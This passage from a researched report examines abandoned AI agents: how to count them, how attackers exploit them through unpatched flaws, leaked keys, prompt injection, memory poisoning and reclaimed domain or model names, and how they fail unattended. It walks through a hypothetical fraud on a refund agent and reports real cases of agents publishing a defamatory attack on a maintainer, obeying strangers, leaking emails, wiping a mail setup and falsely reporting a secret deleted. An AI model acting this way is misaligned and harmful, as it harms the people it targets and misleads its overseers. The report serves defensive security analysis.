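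This query comes closer to counting orphaned agents than any measure based on idleness, because it finds ownerless agents whether or not they still run. It would also catch an owner whose account the company had disabled but not deleted, the kind of case that Semperis found Entra's overview page could miss for sponsors. But the query checks the status of the owner's account, not whether anybody watches the agent. It misses an agent whose owner has moved to another department and forgotten it, because the owner's account is still enabled. It would also list an agent as orphaned if a colleague had taken it over but the record still named a former owner whose account was disabled.

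The query excludes agents registered through Agent 365, Microsoft's newer system for managing agents. Microsoft has since replaced the table that the query reads with one for agents managed through Agent 365, so security teams need an updated query. An agent that a contractor built on a rented server, such as the travel firm's refund agent, might not be in either table. The travel firm would also have had no security team to run a query after it closed.

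Since 2025 Microsoft has also offered administrators a dashboard card, "Missing an Owner", that counts agents without a valid owner in Copilot, its AI assistant. Many companies can therefore already see how many ownerless agents they have in part of their systems. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* does not give a total across customers. Such a total, along with the number of agents searched, would be the best available estimate of how common ownerless agents are in large companies.

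### Agents that the surveys leave out

All these figures describe organisations that have a security team or buy security software. The largest group they leave out is probably individuals. A hobbyist who sets up an agent to sort mail or watch prices has no IT department, does not appear in any vendor's customer data, and may lose interest. The figures also leave out small firms without security staff and firms that have closed, even though closed firms' agents are the most likely to have no operator.

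Companies also use agents that come inside products they bought for another purpose. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that, in the organisations studied, nearly 1,000 outside products with built-in AI did not use single sign-on, the central login companies use to control staff accounts. This is a count of products, each of which may contain several agents or none.

Internet scans could find some of the agents that individuals run. OpenClaw, for example, is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer or a rented server and send it instructions through chat apps. If its control page is open to the internet, a scanner can find it much as the router scanners find an old D-Link router. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* that the security company Sophos considers business AI tools the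 fastest-growing source of new exposure, so scans will probably find more agents each year.

A scan would still give a poor count of abandoned agents. It misses any agent that only makes outgoing connections, including a properly protected one whose owner has died. It may reveal that an agent runs outdated software, which is evidence that nobody maintains it, but it cannot show whether the owner reads the agent's messages. Repeated scans would help a little, because an agent that stays on the same old version for a year is more likely to be neglected, like the Ubiquiti routers that kept the names intruders had given them.

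Abandoned agents that fund themselves on a blockchain are similarly hard to count. Anyone can see the payments from an agent's wallet, but they look the same whether the owner is monitoring the agent or has lost the wallet's key.

### What a sound census would measure

A census would have to start with a random sample of organisations, including small ones and ones that recently closed, and a separate sample of individuals. Sample size matters less, since a random sample of about 1,100 agents would be enough to estimate the share of orphaned agents to within three percentage points, and Arrakis examined thousands. Sampling whole companies would require more agents, because agents in the same company tend to have similar problems.

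For each agent, researchers would record when it last ran, how often it is supposed to run, whether its software still receives fixes, whether anyone installs them, which of its credentials still work, and whether an outsider could start it. To find out whether it has an operator, they could email the person named as responsible and ask them to pause the agent for an hour. Anyone who could do that within two weeks would count as an operator. Getting no reply would be weaker evidence that the agent has no operator, since people ignore email, so the researchers would need to follow up by phone. Repeating the survey every six months would also show how long abandoned agents last.

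Model providers may be best placed to draw such a sample, because they can see which API keys are still in use and who pays for them, whether a company or an individual. They would miss dormant agents and agents whose model runs on the owner's computer.

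## How can an attacker use an agent that nobody maintains?

An attacker can get into an abandoned agent in the same ways as a maintained one. Its software may have a known flaw, one of its keys may have leaked, an email it reads may contain planted instructions, or it may fetch files from a domain that someone else now owns. The attacker mainly gains time from the neglect, because nobody installs the fix, replaces the key, or notices the dozens of failed attempts before one works.

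### Flaws that nobody fixes

Langflow is free software for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, with little programming. Its servers often store the keys that agents need to use model providers and cloud services. A critical flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-0768, gives an outsider full control of the server. VulnCheck detected more than 50 attempts to exploit it within a few hours on August 30, 2026, and the count reached 360 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). The attackers searched for stored passwords and keys, including those for OpenAI and Amazon's cloud.

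The servers they reached were decoys that VulnCheck runs with known flaws to see what attackers do. The attempts show that somebody is looking for vulnerable Langflow servers, but not how many real servers they have taken over.

In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity describe two intruders who broke into Langflow by different paths. The Hacker News reported that one installed software for returning to the machine later and a program that collects credentials. The other made the server mine cryptocurrency, switched off its activity log, and began scanning for further targets. The sudden loss of the log would warn anyone monitoring the server.

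Langflow has had several such flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) covers one that became public on April 7, 2025 and was on CISA's list of exploited flaws within a month. Version 1.3.0 fixed it, but social media posts that Intruder collects still reported attacks on it in November 2026, 19 months later. Langflow's developers took six months to acknowledge and fix another flaw, according to The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again*, and VulnCheck saw attackers using it in June 2026. Version 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

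A copy of Langflow installed in March 2025 and then forgotten would have the first of these flaws. It would probably have some of the later ones too, but not those that developers introduced after its release. Careful operators were also exposed during the six months without a fix, but only until they installed version 1.9.0.

An attacker also has to reach the software. An agent that only makes outgoing connections is much harder to attack this way than one with a control page open to the internet.

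### How fast unpatched software decays

People found far more software flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's new entries in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, had passed 100,000. VulnCheck counted 100,222 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

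Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck's often-quoted figure is 1.4%. According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), in the first half of 2026 the company added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers had used, and it divided that number by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Many of the 495 had been published earlier, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will eventually use a particular new flaw.

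For an agent that nobody updates, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the percentage of flaws exploited, because old flaws stay open while new ones arrive. In the first half of the year, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months and the number of published flaws rose by 45%, which suggests that attackers were not keeping up during that period. Cornelißen gives a later figure of 1,363 exploited flaws for the year to mid-November. If VulnCheck counted them the same way, the rate rose from about 83 a month before July to nearly 200 a month afterwards, and exploitation has since grown about as fast as discovery.

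Attackers also exploit flaws sooner than they used to. Garrity found that among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Installing updates every month would usually be soon enough, but twice a year usually would not. For 23% of the exploited flaws, however, the first attacks came on or before the day of publication, too early for even the most diligent operator. In the worst cases, CISA now gives American federal agencies three days to install a fix. The travel firm's refund agent had gone 18 months without a fix by the time the firm closed.

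These figures cover all kinds of software. Only 28 of the 495 exploited flaws were in AI products, a category that includes tools for training models as well as agents. How quickly an unmaintained agent becomes insecure depends on the few dozen programs it consists of, and some of those may go years without a serious flaw.

### Working keys and open triggers

An attacker who has an agent's key can use it without the agent. Keys leak when a developer publishes code without removing them, when a laptop is stolen, or when someone breaks into a server like the Langflow decoys. Some attackers now use AI agents to look for keys. According to one of the posts that Intruder reproduces, Microsoft saw such an agent go from searching GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, to copying secrets out of a company's cloud vault in five minutes.

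Few operators could react within five minutes, so an operator would not have stopped that theft. An operator might still notice strange charges on the next bill and cancel the key. If nobody reads the bill, the attacker can take their time using the key or selling it.

An attacker who has no key can use an open trigger to make an agent act with its own key. About a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis study had such a trigger. The damage depends on what the agent does with the attacker's request. If the request only starts a fixed job, such as compiling a sales report, the attacker can run up the bill or flood somebody with reports. If the agent passes the text of the request to its model, the attacker can try to tell the agent what to do.

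If a trigger accepts the same request more than once, an attacker who has obtained a copy of a genuine request can send it again. An agent that pays refunds might then pay the same claim twice.

Pogorelec also warns that some agents can hand a task to another agent and receive the result. The second agent uses its own credentials, so the first can obtain information that it lacks permission to access directly. A forgotten agent with few permissions could therefore give an attacker access to a well-maintained one with many. The operator of the second agent would see only a request from a familiar colleague's system.

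A dormant agent should in one respect be easier to protect than a busy one, because a sudden run after eight idle months is a clear sign of trouble, while one extra run among thousands is hard to spot. Companies could set an alarm for such runs, but it has to reach somebody who knows what the agent was for.

### Planted instructions

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An attacker might therefore send the refund agent an email with a sentence that appears to come from the firm's management and announces a new refund policy. Developers can train a model to resist such text and filter what reaches it, but no known patch removes the weakness.

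*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test, a competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. Even a low success rate can be enough, because an attacker can usually try again. Using a selection of the successful attacks, the researchers got nearly every agent to break most of the rules they tested within 10 to 100 tries.

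An attack that rarely works on a single try can become likely to succeed when repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 3.3%, that chance is 29% for ten attempts and 97% for a hundred. When *p* is 1%, it is still 63% for a hundred attempts. These numbers are only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, and some agents are much harder to fool than others.

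Neglect adds most to the risk of prompt injection by letting an attacker keep trying. Anyone who read the agent's log would probably notice thirty strange emails from one sender in a week, and could then block the sender. If nobody reads the log, the attacker can continue for as long as the agent runs.

Planted text can also outlast the message that carried it if the agent saves it in memory and consults it later. Dong, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*. They acted as ordinary users, who could question an agent and read its answers but could not access its files. The agent saved its past cases as examples for later ones. Through a series of questions, the researchers got it to save misleading examples more than 95% of the time. When another user later asked a related question, those examples led the agent to the wrong action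 about 70% of the time in most tests. The attack made one agent, which worked with medical records, look up a different patient from the one the user had asked about.

The attack depends on a memory that all users share. The refund agent is vulnerable because it keeps all its customers' cases in one file. An assistant that kept each person's history separate would be much less exposed. An operator who found a false entry could delete it, but an orphaned agent has no operator, so the entry stays and can affect decisions months after the attacker has lost interest.

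An old agent may be easier to fool than a new one, depending partly on its model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with newer safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, and both the model and the filters had improved, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the model. Zou and colleagues found only a weak relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. A newer model is therefore likely to be safer if its maker has trained it to resist these attacks, but otherwise it may not be.

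Unlike a router, an agent can improve without anybody maintaining it, because its model can be upgraded remotely. Some developers request a fixed version of a model, and their agent keeps that version's weaknesses for as long as the provider offers it. Others request whatever version is current, and the provider upgrades the agent's model even if the agent's operator no longer exists. The contractor's choice at installation may therefore determine how well the refund agent resists planted text three years later. The rest of the agent still becomes outdated, including any filter the contractor wrote to block the attacks known at the time.

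### Names that now belong to someone else

Software often relies on a name rather than a particular computer or file. For example, a program may be set to fetch updates from a certain web domain and accept whatever it finds there. If the domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and decide what the program receives. A program can guard against this by checking each file for a digital signature that only the original maker can produce, but many programs do not.

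Baines (2026), in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, found an unregistered domain name in a cheap router that VulnCheck had bought on Amazon. The router's software included a hidden program that regularly contacts a control server and carries out any commands it receives. Some copies of the program use the domain as a backup. VulnCheck registered it in August 2026, and routers began contacting it immediately.

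By August 21, 392 routers had contacted VulnCheck, 390 of them in China. One had been sending requests for nearly two years without a break. The program does not check who answers, so a criminal who registered the domain before VulnCheck did could have taken control of all of them. VulnCheck calls the domain "forgotten" but does not establish whether anyone had registered it before, so the program's makers may never have claimed it, rather than letting it lapse. The hidden program's main domain still worked, and VulnCheck thinks many more routers carry the program.

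*8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, covers a wider range of software. The security company watchTowr looked for abandoned Amazon storage areas, which companies use to keep files for download. Each storage area has a unique name that another customer can take once the owner deletes the area. The researchers found about 150 abandoned names in software, documents and websites, mostly by searching material connected with governments, large companies and major free software projects. They registered the names and recorded who requested which files. The project cost just over $400.

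Over two months the addresses received more than eight million requests, including some from NASA, military networks and banks. The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs and templates for setting up cloud servers, among other things. watchTowr could have answered any of them with a malicious file. It did not, and Amazon later took over the addresses so that nobody else could use them.

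Eight million is the number of requests, and one machine that checks for updates every few minutes can make thousands in two months. The researchers also looked for well-known organisations, so their results don't show how common the problem is. The results do show that having security staff is not enough, since NASA and the banks have plenty. Their machines kept requesting files that had been missing for months or years, and either nobody saw the errors or nobody acted on them.

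Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, also points out that the software's maker has lost the channel for sending repairs, and often its only way to find out who still uses the product. Even a maker that wanted to help could not reach an agent that fetches its updates from the old address.

*Model Namespace Reuse*, a September 2025 study by Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, comes closest to covering AI agents. Developers share AI models on the website Hugging Face, and programs download a model using its author's name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, the author's name becomes available again. A stranger can register it, upload a harmful model under the old model's name, and wait for programs to download it.

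The researchers tried this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. In each case, they took over an author's name and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, the code gave them access to the machine it ran on. On Google's service, that machine was a closed-off environment with limited reach. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks the deployment of those models. The researchers also found thousands of free software projects whose code contains names that an attacker could take over, and Google's scans do not protect these projects.

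Saraf and Balassiano distinguish two ways in which an account name on Hugging Face can become free. If a model's author deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that request it fail. An operator who maintained the agent would notice the failure and choose another model, perhaps before a stranger took the name. If the author transfers the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and programs keep working. When a stranger later registers the old name, the redirect ends and programs receive the stranger's model without interruption, so even an attentive operator could miss the change.

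The refund agent is safe from this attack because it rents its model from a provider. An agent that keeps a downloaded copy of its model is also safe until somebody reinstalls the agent or a restart makes it download the model again.

Criminals already exploit abandoned cloud resources and expired domains. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, describes a group called Hazy Hawk that takes over abandoned cloud resources that an organisation's web address still points to. This lets the group put its own content on the organisation's website. Software packages have the same weakness. In 2022, somebody registered the expired email domain of the volunteer behind ctx, a small Python package, and used it to reset the volunteer's password. They then released a version of ctx that stole cloud keys from the machines that installed it.

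One domain name can affect many machines. *Unregistered domain vulnerability exposed more than 25000 systems to risk* describes how researchers registered the unclaimed update domain of an unwanted program that switches off antivirus protection. About 25,000 internet addresses contacted it.

An operator's own domain can expire too. Whoever registers the travel firm's expired domain can receive mail sent to the firm's old addresses. That mail could include password-reset messages for any account that still lists one of those addresses, such as the account that controls the server.

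### How a stranger could use the refund agent

Suppose the travel firm closed in October. The booking system is gone, but the mailbox, the website, the model and the payment account still work. Suppose too that the agent can pay refunds by bank transfer, because some customers' cards expire before they claim.

A stranger who has read about the closure writes to the refunds address and asks for a refund for a trip that never existed. The agent tries to look up the booking, gets an error, and replies that it cannot confirm the claim. The stranger now knows that a program is answering and that it can no longer check anything. While the firm was open, customers would have complained about the broken search within a day or two, and the office manager could have paused the agent until it worked again.

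Over the next three weeks, the stranger sends several dozen claims, worded differently. The agent rejects nearly all of them and logs each one. The office manager's Friday check would have caught the first batch within a week. Blocking the sender might have delayed a determined attacker only briefly, but the manager would have known that an attack was under way.

One of the messages includes a false notice that the firm is closing down and will now pay claims without checking the booking. The agent accepts the notice and saves a summary in its memory file. Whenever it later consults earlier cases, it finds what looks like a precedent for paying. An operator who saw the first odd payment could have traced it to the memory entry and deleted that entry.

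The stranger then claims €480 at a time under different names. Another message might persuade the agent to exceed its €500 limit, but the stranger doesn't need to take that risk. If the agent refers a larger claim to the office manager, the message goes to a mailbox that nobody opens. With twenty-five successful claims, the stranger would take €12,000 that would otherwise go to the firm's real customers and other creditors.

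The office manager's Friday check would have limited the attack to days instead of months, but it would not have prevented every loss. If the false notice had worked on a Monday, the stranger could have received four days of payments before the check.

The payment company or a liquidator could also have stopped the attack without watching the agent. Many payment companies send refunds only to the card that made the original payment, and if this one did, the stranger would have earned nothing from an invented booking. A liquidator could have ended the attack by promptly freezing the firm's accounts. The contractor could also have written the loop to refuse payment whenever the booking search fails. No email could change that rule, because the loop would apply it rather than the model.

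### Has anyone attacked an orphaned agent?

No public report appears to document an attack through an agent that investigators knew had no operator. The Langflow attacks that VulnCheck recorded in August hit decoys that VulnCheck had set up. Pogorelec describes what outsiders could do with the idle agents in the Arrakis study but gives no example of anyone doing it. VulnCheck, watchTowr and Unit 42 registered the lapsed names themselves to study them. The routers that contacted VulnCheck's domain were not AI agents, and as far as anyone can tell, neither were most of the machines that contacted watchTowr's addresses.

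Attackers have probably broken into some orphaned agents. Thousands of people run Langflow, and automated attacks scan the internet for vulnerable copies and target them whether or not anyone operates the server. These break-ins would rarely become public, because companies usually discover attacks when an employee notices something or a customer complains, and a closed company no longer has employees or customers. If an attacker stole the agent's model API key, the only sign might be unusual use on the provider's side, which the provider would attribute to a paying customer.

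Attackers may also have little reason to seek out orphaned agents. Many maintained agents are badly protected, and they belong to companies that still have money and fresh data. An orphaned agent becomes less valuable to a thief as its accounts close. An attacker could still use it, like a hijacked router, to attack others with little chance of being noticed, but a cheap rented server offers much the same. The agent is more useful than the server only while its credentials still open other systems.

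## What can go wrong with no attacker involved?

An abandoned agent can do harm even if nobody attacks it. Its instructions, schedules and memory stay the same while the business, the software and the language model around it change, and no operator corrects the mismatch. Most of these failures probably do little harm. In the best-known public case, from February 2026, an agent published a written attack on a volunteer programmer. The agent did have an operator, but the programmer could not identify them.

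### Instructions that no longer fit

An agent's instructions describe the business as it was when somebody wrote them. Suppose the travel firm starts letting customers cancel within 30 days of booking instead of 14 after the contractor has left. The firm puts the new terms on its website, but nobody edits the refund agent's instructions, so the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who cancel between day 15 and day 30. While the firm is open, the office manager would probably learn of the mistake when the first customer called to complain.

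When something an agent depends on disappears, its language model tends to produce a plausible answer anyway, whereas a traditional program often stops with an error. This makes it harder to notice that an agent is outdated. After the firm closes, the refund agent still refers claims above €500 to the office manager and tells the customer that the manager will decide. A customer who believes this may wait too long to dispute the payment with their bank, since banks usually accept such disputes only for a few months.

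### Tasks that outlive their purpose

The tianpan.co blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* gives an invented example of an outdated recurring task. A user asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the connection. The task still runs every week, using a key that no longer works. It posts to a closed chat channel and charges a budget that nobody reviews.

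The post argues that asking the user for an end date at the start would help only a little, because people who want something done every week rarely know when it should stop. The user also never learns where the task is stored, because the agent set it up.

The refund agent might have a scheduled task that emails all customers whose claims are waiting for the manager's approval every Monday to say that the firm is still reviewing them. After the firm closes, those emails would keep giving customers a reason not to go to their bank.

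Agents can also turn a short request into a permanent task. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents built with OpenClaw, free agent software, in a laboratory over two weeks in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers took part, and many tried to make the agents misbehave. Each agent ran day and night on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

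One researcher asked an agent, Ash, to keep writing the time into a file and to check that the file stayed up to date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files. Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two programs running.

Early in the experiment, scheduled tasks often failed to run, until an upgrade to OpenClaw on February 10 fixed the fault. A similar fix could start a task that its owner had forgotten about because it had never run. An orphaned agent that updates itself may therefore be less predictable than one stuck on old software.

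Even an instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to get right. At first the agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers then limited it to unread messages. If the refund agent had the same rule and the mail company changed how it marks messages as read, the agent might process old claims again and pay some customers twice.

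### A new model under the old name

If the refund agent always uses the current version of its model, its decisions can change when the provider upgrades the model. The contractor adjusted the wording of the instructions until the old version behaved well, so the new version may apply them differently even if it does better on most tests. For example, the instructions might allow refunds for customers who "could not reasonably travel". The old version might have required a doctor's note, while the new one accepts any mention of illness.

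Suppose the firm gets 40 claims a month averaging €200, and the share the agent approves rises from 60% to 75%. The firm then pays out an extra €1,200 a month. No single decision looks odd, but someone who compared the monthly totals would notice the increase.

Shapira and colleagues did not test model updates, but they found that a provider can disrupt an agent's work without explaining why. They asked Quinn, an agent that used Kimi, about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn gathered the information and began to write it up, but the reply broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened when they asked about research into topics that models refuse to discuss. The researchers noticed because they were waiting for the answers. If a provider introduced a filter that blocked descriptions of injuries, the refund agent might stop answering customers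 who had cancelled after an accident. If the agent were orphaned, nobody at the firm would see the errors.

### Mistakes that stay in memory

The refund agent consults earlier cases when it decides new ones, so one mistake can affect later decisions. After the booking system closes, the agent searches for an honest customer's booking, finds nothing, refuses the refund, and records that the booking does not exist. When the customer writes again with a copy of the ticket, the agent finds its own note, takes it as a sign that the claim is false, and refuses again. An attacker could plant a similar false note, but here the agent wrote it during normal work.

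An agent can also say it has corrected its behavior without saving the correction to memory. Mira, another agent in the experiment, said it had learned a lesson and would stop carrying out one researcher's requests to move files. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this rule in Mira's memory, so they could not tell whether Mira would follow it later.

Agents can also let their storage fill up. When a researcher asked Mira and a fourth agent, Doug, to remember all their conversations, each started a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Neither agent had warned its owner about the growing storage use.

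That was a deliberate test, and ordinary use would fill a disk more slowly. At 40 claims a month and 10 MB of scanned documents per claim, the refund agent would take just over four years to fill the 20 GB of storage each agent had in the experiment. Wrong entries will probably cause trouble well before then.

### When two agents answer each other

Two agents that each reply to every message can keep a conversation going with no person involved. Shapira and colleagues tried to produce such a loop by telling Ash and a fifth agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The agents continued for about an hour, designing a set of rules for working together, and then switched off the scheduled tasks that had kept the exchange going.

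The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which providers usually charge. The later version, which links to the logs, gives the duration as one hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents will answer each other indefinitely. At $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents.

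The experiment began with a false alarm, when an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut Flux down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code for comparison. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not step in, and Flux ended the exchange after about six minutes.

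The refund agent could get into a loop with an airline's automated claims desk. The airline's system answers each email by asking for a reference number, and the refund agent replies that it needs the airline's reference first. At one reply a minute and two cents a reply, the travel firm would pay €28.80 a day. The mail company might also block the firm's address for sending too many messages, and real customers would get no replies. The contractor could prevent this by limiting the number of replies per conversation.

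### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands it. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

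The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

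No one knew who ran the agent, and Shambaugh publicly asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. Activity records in a later post on The Shamblog show that the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology but left the attack online, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

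The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single provider saw everything it did. The operator had told it to create scheduled tasks for finding projects, submitting code and answering comments, and to keep a blog about its work.

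The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The agent's personality came from a file that OpenClaw calls its "soul". The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down if it was right. The operator did not know when that last instruction had appeared. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, so the agent may have changed its own instructions in a way nobody chose.

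The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, they deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, and the agent's GitHub profile had a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely". The deletion stopped the agent but probably also destroyed records that could have shown who wrote which instructions.

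In the last of the four posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the posts and the steady activity through the night support the first explanation. The percentages are one person's estimates, and the operator's account cannot be checked. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, describes the agent only as having "allegedly" published the post.

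MJ Rathbun had an operator who received its messages, corrected it once, and could delete it at any time, so it was not an orphaned agent. The case is mainly evidence of the harm an untraceable operator can cause other people. Shambaugh's difficulty was that nobody outside could identify the operator, and OpenClaw's makers have no central way to switch off an agent on somebody else's computer.

The case still gives some idea of what a missing operator would change. If the operator's account is true, the attack would probably have happened in the same way without them, because they did not review posts before publication. But with an orphaned agent, nobody would have told it to behave better, or answered Shambaugh's appeal and deleted it. The case is not an example of slow decay, because OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks when the attack appeared.

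### Strangers' orders and absent owners

In a laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look openly harmful, including running commands and moving files, even when the request did nothing for the owner. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine, none of which concerned that researcher. The researcher had pressed Ash by claiming that the matter was urgent, but many of the other requests involved no trick.

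In another test, a researcher complained about being named in one of Ash's public posts and rejected each remedy Ash offered. Ash removed names from its memory and finally agreed to leave the Discord server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it. This went on for over an hour, until Ash's owner told it that it could stay, and it immediately agreed. An orphaned agent would have had no owner to intervene.

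Owners also repaired damage. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its whole local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash had said the secret was gone, but the original email was still in the online mailbox.

None of the six agents was orphaned, and all were new. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. The experiment shows that these failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. It is more relevant to the refund agent than to a private assistant, because the refund agent's job is to act on emails from strangers.

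### Do idle agents merely waste money?

Most forgotten agents probably do little except run up small bills. Most of the failures tianpan.co lists are similarly minor, such as a message to a channel that no longer exists or a request with a cancelled key. The dormant agents in the Arrakis study had not run for at least 60 days, so they could hardly have harmed anyone on their own in that time. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely acted unprompted, although they had the means to, and usually asked for instructions even when told to work independently.

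The reply is probably right about most idle agents, but it does not apply to orphaned agents that still run every day. It is also less convincing for agents that pay people, write to customers or publish material. The refund agent's weekly emails would cost the firm almost nothing, but a customer who trusted them could lose the price of a holiday.

Incident reports could test the claim that orphaned agents merely waste money if they recorded whether anyone was watching the agent and could have stopped it. Researchers could test the claim better by following a random sample of orphaned agents for a year, listing everything they did to outside systems, and asking the people affected whether they had lost anything. They would also need a comparison group of supervised agents doing similar work, since those make mistakes too. If none of 300 orphaned agents harmed anyone during the year, the share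 of all orphaned agents that cause harm in a year would probably be below 1%. If several did, and the supervised agents did not, the claim would be hard to defend.

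## Do abandoned agents stop by themselves?

The harm an orphaned agent can do depends partly on how long it keeps running. A router needs only electricity and an internet connection, so it can work for ten years after its last patch. Most agents also need a paid language model, a host and valid credentials. An agent that uses a fixed version of a provider's model will probably stop within about two years of losing its operator, because the provider will withdraw that version. One that runs its own copy of a model may last as long as the computer does.

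### Payments, keys and interfaces

The refund agent would stop at once if the model provider could no longer charge the travel firm's card, because the loop would get no more decisions to carry out. If the host closed the server for non-payment, the program, its memory file and its stored keys would disappear. Losing any other account would change what the agent does but would not stop it.

A bank eventually closes a bankrupt firm's account, which limits how long that firm's agents can run. A forgotten agent at a company still in business can run much longer. If it makes 3,000 model calls a month at one cent each, it would cost $30, or 0.06% of a $50,000 monthly model bill, and few accountants would ask about it. The company card will expire after a few years, but card networks often pass the new number to businesses that bill regularly. There appear to be no public figures on how often a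 failed payment stops an agent.

An expired key stops an agent only if the agent needs the system that the key gives access to. Many keys, including some in the Arrakis study, never expire.

A provider can also close an interface that agents depend on. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, one of its tools for creating agents, on November 30. It would also end reusable prompts on that date. These let developers keep an agent's instructions on OpenAI's servers. Developers had to move the instructions into their own code, and an agent with no developer to do this would lose them.

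### How long a model stays available

Model providers withdraw old versions on announced dates, after which requests for them return an error. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page now promises at least 60 days' notice. In August 2025, it promised at least six months, subject to a footnote, and said that each new model would remain available for at least a year.

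Actual notice periods vary. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI gave about three months' notice for one chat version of GPT-4o. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for the remaining text versions of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1, although its policy is to give six for generally available models.

The same model can also have different end dates on different services:

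| Model version | Service | End date | Approximate age at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Microsoft's cloud, standard deployments | March 31, 2026 | 20 months |
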